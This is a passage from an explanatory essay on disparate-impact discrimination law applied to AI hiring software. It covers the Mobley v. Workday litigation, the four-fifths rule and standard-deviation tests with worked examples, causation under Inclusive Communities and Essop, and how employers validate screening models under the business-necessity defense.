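
Mobley next asked to notify other older applicants so that they could join his age claim. People take part in this kind of collective action only if they opt in. Lin agreed in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, May 16, 2025).

Workday argued that its customers had nothing in common because each could turn the AI features on or off and give them as much weight as it liked. Lin replied that the applicants shared a "unified policy," which was Workday's use of its AI recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" them. In her view, the question of whether that system had a disparate impact on people over 40 had the same answer for all the applicants, even if the effect was larger at some employers than others. She compared the case to a national company that uses the same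 promotion system everywhere but shows a disparity only in some regions.

The collective covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through the platform since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations." Applicants met Lin's definition of this phrase if Workday's AI had assessed their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and Workday had either passed the result to the employer or rejected them automatically. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, grades the fit between an applicant and a job posting as strong, good, fair or low. Someone graded "low" could qualify, but Lin left the parties to work out whether "good" counted as a recommendation. She excluded people whom the software had screened using only criteria the employer had chosen.

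Workday warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in this period, and that hundreds of millions of people might join the collective. The 1.1 billion figure covers applications, not people, and includes rejections in which AI played no part. Lin called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits she had set, and added that the scale of an alleged wrong did not justify keeping it from people. Press and academic accounts often use the figure to describe the collective. Chang, for example, describes the certification as "aggregating approximately 1.1 billion processed applications."

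All this was preliminary. The plaintiffs needed only a plausible case that they were alike, and winning only allowed them to send out notices. On July 29, 2025, Lin extended the collective to applicants assessed with features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. Workday argued that these were separate products with different algorithms, but Lin left that argument for a later stage. She approved a notice plan on December 2.

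#### The rulings of 2026

Workday then argued that the age discrimination law lets only employees, not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. HR Dive reports that the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had accepted that view. An older applicant who sued in Illinois or Florida would therefore probably lose on this point. Lin rejected the argument in an order of March 6, 2026, which the employment lawyer Heather Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Workday had cited a failed attempt in Congress to add applicants expressly, and *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to defer to agencies on unclear statutes. Lin considered the earlier rulings in favor of applicants sound without such deference. The disagreement between courts makes this a natural point for appeal, but according to Law360's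 *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin refused that summer to let Workday appeal before the case ended.

The March order also dismissed claims under California's employment discrimination law because plaintiffs from other states had not connected them to California, but the plaintiffs succeeded when they tried again. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that in her order of June 22, 2026, Lin accepted the allegation that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She also held that Workday can be liable under California law for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers are liable. The ruling matters beyond this case because many AI developers have their headquarters in the state.

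In September 2026, the plaintiffs were seeking to turn the rest of the case into a class action, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings Workday made in response on November 10. One opposed the class action, and the other asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined.

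Both filings dispute that there was a single policy. Workday says that two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. It says there is no evidence that its AI assessed most of the people who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not.

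If applicants fare equally badly where the AI is off, their rejections are weak evidence about the AI's effect. But Workday is comparing applicants' own accounts, and a proper comparison would need rejection rates by age for similar jobs. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the parties exchanged did not include it. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

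### When two companies shape one result

Workday describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. An employer might say that it relied on a product it could not inspect, and both statements can be true. In the invented company, a developer could have supplied the ranking and the employer could have decided to interview only the top half, but neither choice alone would have produced the fourfold gap.

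Title VII applies to any employer that "uses" a practice with an unjustified disparate impact, and buying the practice from someone else is no defense. The main difficulty is evidence. A single employer may have too few applicants for a disparity to show. The developer could pool results from thousands of employers, but Workday's contracts, for example, bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data without a court order. Even when a developer has tested for bias, the results may stay secret. Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that on May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it.

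Lin's line between the vendor's judgment and the employer's criteria is also less clear for software that learns. Mobley alleges that one Workday product can observe that an employer disfavors members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday says the product only connects employers to other companies' tools. If the allegation were true, neither the employer nor the developer would have written a rule against the group. It still seems right to hold both responsible, since the employer would have supplied the bias and the developer would have built software that copied it.

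Responsibility is even harder to assign when the AI model is general-purpose. If an employer pastes a stack of résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best ten, the chatbot does far more than a spreadsheet would, so its developer might look like an agent under Lin's test. But an agent normally agrees to act for someone, or at least knowingly does the work, and the developer may not know that anyone is using its product to hire. The case for liability would be much stronger if the developer had sold the model as a recruiting tool.

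Companies can settle some of this by contract. A developer might require its customers to cover any damages it has to pay, or a large employer might demand the same from a small developer. These terms don't bind the rejected applicant, who never signed them, but they determine which company pays and therefore which has a reason to look for the problem. If the developer can pass the whole cost to its customers, it has less reason to fix a bad target that only it can change. Colorado's 2026 AI law, which repealed the state's earlier duty of care, limits contracts that shift liability for discrimination in this way.

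## Measuring the disparity and proving its cause

After naming a practice, the plaintiff has to show that one group passes it at a lower rate than another and that the practice causes the difference. Suppose a screening model passes 180 of 600 job applicants in group A and 84 of 400 in group B, for selection rates of 30 and 21 percent. A court would have to decide whether that gap is large enough to make the employer justify the model.

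### The four-fifths rule and the two-standard-deviation test

The four-fifths rule compares a group's selection rate with the highest group's rate:

ratio = 21% ÷ 30% = 0.70

A ratio below 0.80 counts as a warning sign under guidelines on hiring tests that four federal agencies issued in 1978. The guidelines say agencies will "generally" treat such a ratio as evidence of adverse impact, their term for a disparate impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces the rule to California guidance from 1972. By one account from its drafters, 80 percent was a compromise between those who wanted 70 and those who wanted 90. The drafters chose a simple ratio because enforcement staff could not run statistical tests. The federal agencies also needed a quick way to sort cases, since the EEOC faced as many as 80,000 investigations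 a year. The EEOC has since proposed withdrawing the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The two-standard-deviation test asks how easily luck could produce the gap:

z = (rate A − rate B) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/nA + 1/nB)]

Here nA and nB are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the overall pass rate, 26.4 percent. The denominator is one standard deviation, the typical size of a gap due to luck, which is about 2.8 percentage points. The actual gap is 9 points, so z is about 3.2. If the model favored neither group, luck would produce a gap this wide only about 0.2 percent of the time.

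By convention, a gap is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as wide less than 5 percent of the time, which means a z of about 2 or more. In *Castaneda v. Partida*, a 1977 case about the selection of grand jurors in Texas, the Supreme Court spoke of two or three standard deviations. Courts also accept related tests, such as chi-squared and Fisher's exact, which is more reliable for small samples.

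Most trained models give the same file the same score every time, so chance mainly affects who applies. The test treats the 1,000 applicants as a sample of the people the model might have assessed.

### When the tests disagree

Both tests flag the model above, but they can conflict when the number of applicants is much smaller or larger.

| Group A | Group B | Rates | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
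| 180 of 600 | 84 of 400 | 30% and 21% | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| 18 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 1.1 |
| 18,000 of 60,000 | 11,600 of 40,000 | 30% and 29% | 0.97 | 3.4 |

With 100 applicants, the ratio is lower than in the original example, but chance could easily explain it. Two more passes in group B would raise the ratio to 0.83. With 100,000 applicants, chance affects the pass rates much less, so a gap of one percentage point is statistically significant even though the ratio is almost 1. At group A's rate, 400 more people in group B would have passed, compared with only 36 in the original example.

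Courts have no fixed formula for these conflicts. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, report that judges weigh both the size of a gap and its statistical significance. A ratio below four fifths can be enough for a prima facie case, but several appeals courts have given it little weight when the numbers were small. A ratio above four fifths does not protect an employer. The Supreme Court has said the rule "has not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts."

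Practice is not entirely consistent. Fulcrum (2013), a consultancy, criticizes a federal appeals court for upholding a finding, based on the four-fifths rule, that the city of Akron had discriminated. Fulcrum says more rigorous methods supported the opposite conclusion.

The clearest case of a small but significant gap is the First Circuit's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). The ten Black plaintiffs included seven officers whom the Boston police had fired after a hair test indicated cocaine. According to Quimbee's *Jones v. City of Boston*, more than 99 percent of white people and more than 98 percent of Black people tested negative. Califano and Kappelman (2012) report that the trial judge ruled for the city because Black people had passed at a rate at least 97 percent of the white rate. The plaintiffs had pointed to failure rates, but the judge answered that the four-fifths rule applies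 to selection rates rather than exclusion rates.

The ratio can change greatly depending on whether it compares pass rates or failure rates. If 99 percent of one group and 98 percent of another pass, the ratio of pass rates is 0.99, but the second group fails twice as often. The two-standard-deviation test gives the same z either way, which is a good reason to prefer it.

The appeals court reversed the decision. Courthouse News reports that the court gave the example of a department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers. The department could fire 90 Black officers and no white ones without breaking the four-fifths rule, because 82 percent of the Black officers would remain. The court held that plaintiffs who show a statistically significant gap do not also have to show that the gap is large. When the case returned in 2016, the First Circuit explained that the ruling had settled only the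 first stage of proof, so the city could still defend the test.

According to Maatman and Riley (2014), the court was reassured that small gaps would rarely lead to lawsuits, because proving them statistically significant usually takes large samples. That reasoning was sensible for a police department but is much weaker for software. If a million people applied, in the same proportions as above, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be statistically significant. Stenger (2015), in *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston*, argued that the gap should also have to be practically significant, meaning large enough to matter. That argument is stronger for software, though the number of people who lost an opportunity might be a better measure of size than the four-fifths rule.

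### Choices that move the result

Either side can often get a more favorable measure of disparity without changing the model or disputing any decision, because the measure depends on whom they count, where they set the cutoff and how they group the results.

#### The applicant pool

Suppose the job requires a license, and 400 applicants in group A and 210 in group B have one. If everyone who passed was licensed, the pass rates among licensed applicants are 45 and 40 percent. The ratio rises to 0.89 and z falls to 1.2, so neither test shows a problem. Comparing only licensed applicants is fair if nobody disputes the license requirement, but if the plaintiffs are challenging it, the comparison leaves out the people they say the requirement excluded.

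The UK Supreme Court faced this problem in *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017), which decided two appeals together. One concerned Naeem, an imam who worked as a prison chaplain and whose pay rose with length of service. The Prison Service had not put Muslim chaplains on salary until 2002, so they earned less on average than Christian chaplains. An appeal tribunal excluded everyone hired before 2002 from the comparison, which eliminated the gap. The Supreme Court held that the comparison should include everyone the practice affected, whether it helped or hurt them.

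Recruitment can distort the numbers too. If the employer advertises more widely and attracts 200 more applicants from group B, of whom 20 pass, group B's rate falls to 17 percent and the ratio to 0.58. The employer looks worse even though more people in group B passed. The 1978 guidelines allow for this, and for employers whose conduct discourages people from applying. Nor can a disparity in who saw the job ad be detected from a list of applicants.

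Sometimes a plaintiff has to compare a workforce with the general population. Watkins and Chen give the example of women in the fire service in Brooklyn, whose numbers could be compared with the population of Brooklyn, where they serve, or of all New York City, where the department recruits. Courts have rejected some claims because the comparison population was too broad, but have accepted general population figures in others.

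#### The cutoff

The cutoff affects the size of the gap, as shown earlier, and it can also determine which test a model passes. The table shows one model at three cutoffs, assuming that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width and that group B's average is slightly lower.

| Cutoff | Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 480 of 600 (80%) | 285 of 400 (71%) | 0.89 | 3.2 |
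| Original | 180 of 600 (30%) | 84 of 400 (21%) | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| High | 30 of 600 (5%) | 11 of 400 (3%) | 0.55 | 1.8 |

The same scores satisfy the four-fifths rule at the low cutoff and the two-standard-deviation test at the high one. An employer could therefore choose a cutoff that passes whichever test it expects to face. Raghavan and Kim point out that an employer can equalize the pass rates while the ranking still strongly favors one group. If recruiters then work down the list from the top, the ranking will affect who gets a job, but the pass rates will not reveal that effect. Some systems have no cutoff. For example, a language model may write a paragraph about each candidate for a recruiter to read, and neither test can measure a disparity in those written assessments.

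#### The time window

If the 1,000 applications arrived evenly over ten months, each month would resemble the 100-applicant example, with z near 1. An auditor who tested each month separately would usually find no significant disparity, but testing the ten months together would give a z of 3.2.

Longer periods can also mislead, for example if the employer raises the cutoff between spring and fall and group B happens to apply later in the year.

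| Period | Group A passes | Group B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 162 of 450 (36%) | 54 of 150 (36%) |
| Fall | 18 of 150 (12%) | 30 of 250 (12%) |
| Whole year | 180 of 600 (30%) | 84 of 400 (21%) |

These totals are the same as in the original example, but within each season both groups passed at the same rate. The model did not favor group A among people who applied at the same time. The case would instead depend on why the employer raised the cutoff and whether group B had a reason to apply late.

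#### Subgroups

A group's average pass rate can hide a much larger disparity for some of its members. Suppose group B's applicants are 200 women and 200 men, and 26 of the women and 58 of the men pass. The men's rate of 29 percent is almost the same as group A's, but the women's rate is 13 percent, which is 0.43 times group A's. Dividing the data further makes each sample smaller and creates more opportunities for false alarms. If an auditor makes 20 comparisons where no real difference exists, on average one will look statistically significant.

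Combining groups has the opposite problem. In *Essop*, which the UK court decided together with Naeem's case, consultants put all non-white candidates into one group to get more reliable figures, although they had a more detailed breakdown. The employment tribunal left open whether this was appropriate, according to the full judgment in Employment Cases Update's *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency*.

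#### Estimated race

Employers and lenders often have no record of an applicant's race, so analysts estimate it, typically from surname and address. Errors in these estimates can make a disparity look smaller than it is. If an analyst assigns a random 20 percent of each group to the other group, the original example gives, on average, a ratio of 0.82 and a z of 1.9. The model would then pass both tests, even though the true gap has not changed.

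Other errors can exaggerate a gap. In the earlier hypothetical, a company used a model that preferred applicants from the north of a segregated city, and it interviewed 80 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants. An analyst who assumed that all northerners were white and all southerners Black would calculate rates of 100 percent and zero. Address is a particularly poor basis for estimating race when the model also uses address.

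Official workforce data may become scarcer. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* (2026) reports that the EEOC wants to stop requiring tens of thousands of private employers to report the demographic makeup of their workforces each year. Those reports cover employees, not applicants, so they can't be used to calculate selection rates, but they can indicate where to look for disparities.

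### Four-fifths as a setting in software

Many developers check for bias with ready-made software, which often presents the four-fifths rule as though it were the law. Watkins and Chen examined seven such tools and found that six suggested an 80 percent threshold. The threshold was described in one tool's documentation as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC." Another tool applied it to different measures, such as the false positive rate. Some companies sold their tools to lenders, although federal fair lending regulations do not mention the rule. Together, the four free tools had been downloaded more than 600,000 times by February 2022.

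The software also uses a different comparison group. A common definition in computer science compares a minority with the majority group, while the guidelines compare it with the group that has the highest selection rate. The results can therefore differ when a minority has the highest rate, as Black and female candidates did in many of the language model tests described earlier.

Watkins and Chen praise the tool Fairlearn for not suggesting a threshold, but they also found a data scientist who used it, looked for a threshold, and took 80 percent from a rival tool's documentation. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* now treats the four-fifths rule as an example of "very common misuse."

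Raghavan and Kim worry most about developers building models to meet the threshold. A developer can tell training software to find the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.80. It can also test a finished model, remove data that contribute to a gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. Either method can produce a model that avoids a lawsuit without anyone learning why the gap existed. This repeats the problem of the misspecified objective, with the fairness test as the wrong target. Industrial psychologists have long calculated the same ratio, but they traditionally considered it alongside other evidence about whether a test was any good.

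Reaching a ratio of 0.80 may not prevent a lawsuit. In the original example, passing 12 more people in group B would bring the ratio to exactly 0.80, but z would still be 2.1, enough for a prima facie case in a court that requires only statistical significance. The ratio is a poor target and doesn't guarantee legality, but it is useful as an early warning. New York City requires employers to publish similar ratios for some hiring software.

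### Robust causality

A significant gap does not show what caused it. The main U.S. decision on this point is the Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), which concerned federal tax credits for builders of low-income housing. A Texas agency awarded the credits under a points system. The Inclusive Communities Project, a nonprofit that helps low-income families find homes, argued that the agency approved too many projects in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs, which kept Dallas segregated.

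The trial court found a prima facie case based on two statistics. The agency had approved credits for 49.7 percent of proposed units for non-elderly tenants in areas less than 10 percent white, but only 37.4 percent in areas at least 90 percent white. In Dallas, 92 percent of the subsidized units were in neighborhoods where white residents were a minority.

The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but it sent the case back to the lower courts with warnings. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, called for "robust causality." A plaintiff who relies on a statistical disparity must identify a policy of the defendant's that causes it. Kennedy reasoned that defendants should not be liable for "racial disparities they did not create," and that without this safeguard they might adopt racial quotas to protect themselves.

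He also explained how a claim might fail. A developer's choice to build in one place rather than another "may not be a policy at all," and many factors affect such choices. The Texas agency's policy also might not have caused the pattern if federal law, which favored putting these projects in low-income areas, left the agency little discretion.

The phrase leaves unclear whether the plaintiff must show only that the policy produced the unequal result, or also why it affects one group more than another. Kennedy's opinion does not clearly require the second showing, but some courts have applied a strict standard. According to Justia's *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019), the same nonprofit later sued the owners and manager of Dallas apartment complexes that refused tenants with federal housing vouchers. The Fifth Circuit read Kennedy's language as stricter than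 the federal housing regulation and upheld the dismissal of the disparate impact claim because the complaint did not allege enough facts to show robust causation. Bourland (2017), in *Disparate Impact in de Reyes*, complains that the "poorly defined" requirement blurs the line between disparate impact and disparate treatment.

### The unexplained exam in *Essop*

The UK Supreme Court has considered a case about disparities that nobody could explain. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, required employees to pass a Core Skills Assessment to be promoted to certain grades. A 2010 consultants' report found that the pass rate for Black and minority ethnic candidates was 40.3 percent of the rate for white candidates, and that the pass rate for candidates aged 35 or over was 37.4 percent of the rate for younger candidates. Both gaps were very unlikely to be due to chance.

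Essop was the lead claimant among 49 Home Office employees who sued for indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact. The Home Office argued that they had to prove why the exam disadvantaged their group, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Lady Hale, who wrote the judgment, said that no version of the statute had required an explanation. For example, there is no accepted reason why women have on average achieved lower chess grades than men, but requiring a high chess grade for a job would still put women at a disadvantage, and the employer would have to justify the requirement.

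The claimants had to prove a causal link, but only between the exam and the disadvantage. A group may do worse for social or physical reasons, or because of another of the employer's rules, and the reason need not be anyone's fault. Hale accepted statistics as evidence of the link but noted that correlation is not causation.

The Home Office objected that undeserving claimants, such as a candidate who failed because he did not study, could benefit from the claims of deserving ones. Hale answered that an employer may prove that a particular candidate failed for such a reason, and that this candidate has not suffered harm from the exam. She also thought employers should be less reluctant to defend their practices on the merits, since there is "no shame in it." The court sent the claims back to the employment tribunal without deciding whether the exam was unlawful.

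### Which approach suits an opaque model

The two decisions are similar in that both require a link between a practice and a disparity. That link was easier for the Home Office employees to show because both sides agreed which practice was at issue. The decisions differ most when an American court, following the strict reading, demands a detailed causal account before the plaintiff has seen the defendant's evidence.

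*Essop* suits opaque models better because it does not require claimants to explain why a disparity exists. A rejected applicant with enough data could show that a model passed 30 percent of one group and 21 percent of another, even without knowing which features the model used. If the model decides who passes, the link between the practice and the result is direct. To explain the gap, however, the applicant would need the model, the applicants' files and an expert. Even the developer may not know why the gap exists, so strictly requiring an explanation could make the least understandable systems the legally safest to use.

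The defendants' objection is serious, though, because the model may reflect real differences in experience or training that the employer did nothing to create. With enough applicants, almost any useful model will show some statistically significant gap, so the employer would have to defend nearly every model it used. Validating a model and fighting a lawsuit cost money even if the employer wins. Kennedy's worry about quotas is also more realistic for software than for a written exam, because a developer can set the desired ratio before training begins.

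A fair compromise would let plaintiffs rely on the model's results if the gap is large enough to matter, and leave it to the defendant to explain the gap. The defendant is better placed to do so because it can change the model and rerun the same 1,000 files, whereas the Home Office had no comparable way to make its candidates sit a different exam. If retraining without commuting distance raises group B's pass rate from 21 to 28 percent, commuting distance accounts for most of the gap.

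Under this approach, a defendant could still show that the model did not cause the disparity, for example because recruiters had rejected everyone before the model ran. But it would not be a defense that recruiters produced an equally wide gap before they used the model, because that would only show that the old process might have been unlawful too.

### When the model changes during the dispute

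An employer might retrain its model after a lawsuit begins, or a vendor might update it every month, but the people the old version rejected still have a claim. Even if the company has deleted that version, records of who applied and who passed may be enough to prove the disparity. A plaintiff who also has to explain what caused the disparity has a much harder task, because the evidence may have been deleted with the model.

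Retraining also complicates the statistics. A version used for only a month may assess too few people to show a significant gap, while combining versions can create a false one, as in the spring and fall example. An analyst can avoid both problems by comparing the groups within each version and then combining the results.

Another method is to run all 1,000 original applications through the new version. This gives a large sample immediately and shows whether the update fixed the problem for those applicants. But if the new version was trained on those applications, it may do better on them than on new ones, so the employer should also check later applicants.

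A version that screens thousands of people by the same method looks like a policy, so it would be unconvincing for a defendant to argue that each version is a separate decision and, in Kennedy's phrase, not "a policy at all." If the developer retrains on the same target with the same kind of data, it also makes sense to treat the whole series as one practice. Judge Lin's preliminary view of Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy" lends some support to this, though she was not ruling on retraining.

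Naeem's case is the closest precedent for a practice that changes during a dispute. When he joined the salaried staff, a chaplain needed 17 years to reach the top of the pay scale. The Prison Service was shortening this toward six years, but a government pay freeze interrupted the change. By April 2011, Muslim chaplains earned an average of £31,847 and Christian chaplains £33,811. The court asked whether the steps toward the new scale were proportionate, not whether the original scale had been justified. Hale wrote that when an employer is moving toward a fairer system, a tribunal has to consider whether the employer could have removed the disadvantage sooner. Naeem lost because the employment tribunal had found the transition justified, and the higher courts could not overturn its findings of fact.

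A company replacing a biased model could make a similar argument about the time it needs. But it can usually replace a model much faster than the Prison Service could renegotiate a pay scale, and it can often switch off the old model in the meantime.

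## Judging the business-necessity defense

Once a plaintiff has proved that a practice causes a significant gap, the employer has to justify the practice. The screening model discussed earlier passed 30 percent of group A and 21 percent of group B. Suppose the employer compares the model's scores with supervisors' ratings of 150 current employees and finds a correlation of 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Whether that correlation justifies keeping the model depends on how much the employer has to prove, and the Supreme Court and Congress have changed that standard more than once.

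### The paper mill and the prison guard

The most detailed guidance on this sort of evidence comes from *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, a 1975 U.S. Supreme Court case about a paper mill. Until 1964 the mill reserved its skilled jobs for white workers. It then let Black workers transfer into those jobs if they passed two general ability tests, but few did. An official testified that the company had not checked one of the tests, the Wonderlic, against performance at the mill, mainly because of the expense. It had used a national norm as the pass mark, which some white employees in high-ranking jobs could not reach.

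Four months before trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study for plant officials to run. The officials tested 105 employees in ten job groups, and two supervisors ranked each employee against co-workers. In several groups, the high scorers tended to rank high, and the trial judge accepted this as proof that the tests were job related. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed for four reasons.

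- The results were inconsistent. The Wonderlic has two forms that are supposed to be interchangeable, but among six wood yard workers, one form correlated perfectly with the rankings and the other had a correlation of −0.25. Nobody had analyzed which skills each job needed, so the company could not extend a good result from one job to another.
- The rankings were vague. Supervisors had to decide who "did a better job," and the justices saw no way to know what they had meant by it.
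- Most of the employees in the study worked near the top of their departments, while the company used the tests to fill junior jobs. Evidence about senior jobs would count only if most new workers would soon rise to them.
- All but four of the employees were white, and all had experience. The applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white.

The justices endorsed the EEOC's standard, under which a test must be "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of work behavior." They criticized the measure of work and the choice of people, not correlation as such.

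A year later, in *Washington v. Davis*, the U.S. Supreme Court was more lenient about how job performance was measured, accepting training-course results in place of evidence about police work.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) set a stricter standard, at least in its wording. Alabama rejected Dianne Rawlinson's application to be a prison guard because she weighed less than 120 pounds. Together with a minimum height of 5 feet 2 inches, the weight rule excluded 41 percent of American women and less than 1 percent of men. Alabama argued that guards need strength, but it offered no evidence connecting height and weight to the strength the job required. The justices replied that the state could test strength directly, and added in a footnote that a discriminatory practice must be "necessary to safe and efficient job performance."

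Justice William Rehnquist agreed that Alabama had to lose, but thought it might have won if it had argued that guards need to look strong. The state had not made that argument at trial, and he did not think an appeals court should normally make a party's argument for it. If employers must give their own reasons, a company will struggle to defend a model whose workings it can't explain.

### The standard falls and rises again

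The U.S. Supreme Court lowered the standard in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). The five-justice majority left the burden of persuasion with the plaintiff and asked only whether a practice "serves, in a significant way, the legitimate employment goals of the employer." An "insubstantial justification" would fail, but the practice did not have to be essential. The majority thought almost no employer could meet a stricter test.

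Congress responded with the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, finding that *Wards Cove* had weakened civil rights protections. The Act moved the burden of persuasion to the employer and was meant to codify the concepts of "business necessity" and "job related" from *Griggs* and the Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*.

This settled who has to prove the defense but not how much they have to prove, because the earlier decisions did not agree. *Griggs* required a "manifest relationship" to the job, while *Dothard* required necessity. The *Wards Cove* majority had even cited *Griggs* to support its lenient test. The wording of the 1991 amendments does not help much. Under the main rule in the U.S. Code, a practice must be "consistent with business necessity," but two nearby provisions refer to a practice "required by business necessity," which sounds harder to prove. Lower courts have had to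 choose a standard within this range, and in 2026 the Justice Department proposed lowering the standard again.

### Ways to validate a score

Validation is evidence that a test or score measures or predicts what the job requires. The federal guidelines of 1978 recognize three methods.

Criterion validation compares scores with a measure of performance, called the criterion. Albemarle's study was concurrent, meaning it tested people already in the job. In a predictive study, the employer scores applicants, hires without looking at the scores, and later checks who did well. This takes longer, but it tests the people the employer has to choose among.

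In content validation, the employer shows that the test is a sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. A model that reads application files usually can't be validated this way, because applicants don't do any of the work as part of the screening.

Construct validation requires an employer to show that a test measures a trait, such as conscientiousness, and that the trait matters in the job. The employer can't do this if no one knows what a model's score represents. If a language model grades résumés for "leadership," the employer can name the trait but would still need evidence that the grades reflect leadership and not, for example, confident writing.

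That leaves criterion validation as the realistic choice for most trained models, and the employer's correlation of 0.30 is evidence of this type.

### What a correlation of 0.30 proves

With a sample of 150, the correlation is very unlikely to be a fluke. The usual test is:

t = r × √(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²) = 0.30 × √148 ÷ √0.91 ≈ 3.8

Here r is the correlation and n is the number of employees. If scores and ratings were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 0.02 percent of the time. The size of the true correlation is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.44.

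A correlation of 0.30 is useful but modest. If scores and ratings both follow bell curves, about 60 percent of the employees in the top half by score will also be in the top half by rating, compared with 50 percent if they were chosen at random. An employer that hires thousands of people a year might reasonably value that difference.

As with gaps in pass rates, a large sample can make a tiny correlation statistically significant. Among 10,000 employees, a correlation of 0.02 would be significant, although the 60 percent would fall to less than 51. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* therefore proposes that courts judge correlations by flexible tests of reasonableness. This is sensible, but it gives employers less certainty about what will satisfy a judge.

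The 0.30 correlation is also weak evidence if the developer trained the model on the same 150 employees, since a model can fit the quirks of its own training data. Current employees also differ from applicants, as the Supreme Court pointed out in *Albemarle*. This difference can work against the employer. If a company has hired only high scorers, it has no low scorers to compare them with, so the correlation among its staff will probably understate the model's value.

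#### If the ratings are biased

The most serious doubt is about the ratings. Suppose the sample contains 90 people from group A and 60 from group B, who do equally good work. Within each group, ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, but supervisors rate everyone in group B 6.4 points lower than they deserve. A model that gives everyone in group A one score and everyone in group B a lower one would have a correlation of 0.30 with the ratings, even though its scores contain no information about how well anyone works.

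The employer's real model is less crude, since it passes many people in group B. But we can't tell from the 0.30 figure how much of the model's success comes from predicting good work and how much from predicting prejudice.

The employer can learn more by calculating the correlation within each group. The crude model would fail this check because it can't distinguish between members of the same group. A good model might also fail. With only 60 people in group B, a true correlation of 0.30 would miss statistical significance about a third of the time. Passing the check doesn't show that the ratings are fair, either. If supervisors mark down people in group B who have strong accents, a model could learn to do the same and would then predict the ratings within group B.

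A better safeguard is to compare scores with something that depends less on supervisors' opinions, such as error rates. Under the EEOC guidelines that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in 1975, employers were to check their performance measures for anything that would "unfairly depress the scores of minority groups." According to the guidelines, this can happen without prejudice, for example if minority employees are newer and have had less time to learn.

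An employer that discovers the 6.4-point bias cannot simply add points to group B's scores. The U.S. Code prohibits adjusting the results of "employment related tests", or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. If the model counts as such a test, the employer has to correct the bias at its source, for example by collecting better ratings and retraining the model.

### The cutoff needs its own defense

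A valid score does not by itself justify the pass mark. In *Lanning v. SEPTA*, the leading case on this point, applicants to Philadelphia's transit police had to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. About 60 percent of men passed, compared with about 12 percent of women. Nobody doubted that fitness helps police officers, but the women who sued argued that the time limit was stricter than the job required, and many serving officers could not meet it.

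In 1999, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that a cutoff with a disparate impact must measure the minimum qualifications needed to do the job successfully. It rejected the idea that more fitness is always better, because that would justify almost any cutoff. The transit authority that had set the cutoff asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* argued against review, and the Court declined to take the case.

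The transit authority nevertheless won when the case returned to the appeals court in 2002. A study had found that people who passed the run met the job's physical standards 70 to 90 percent of the time, while those who failed met them only 5 to 20 percent of the time. The court thought this was enough to show that the cutoff separated people who could do the job from those who could not.

The screening model cannot do anything like this. Suppose that 80 percent of the 1,000 applicants could do the job satisfactorily and that the model's scores correlate with their true ability at 0.30. Under the bell-curve assumption, about 90 percent of the 264 who pass could do the job, but about 77 percent of the 736 who fail could too, so the model would turn away more than 560 capable people.

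If the employer had only 264 vacancies, it would have had to reject capable applicants anyway, and ranking them by expected performance seems reasonable. The Third Circuit's test, which not all other courts have adopted, therefore suits a pass-fail barrier better than a competition for a fixed number of jobs. But software often rejects applicants below some score before anyone considers how many jobs are open, and in those cases the employer should have to explain why it chose that score.

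### Age claims and European law

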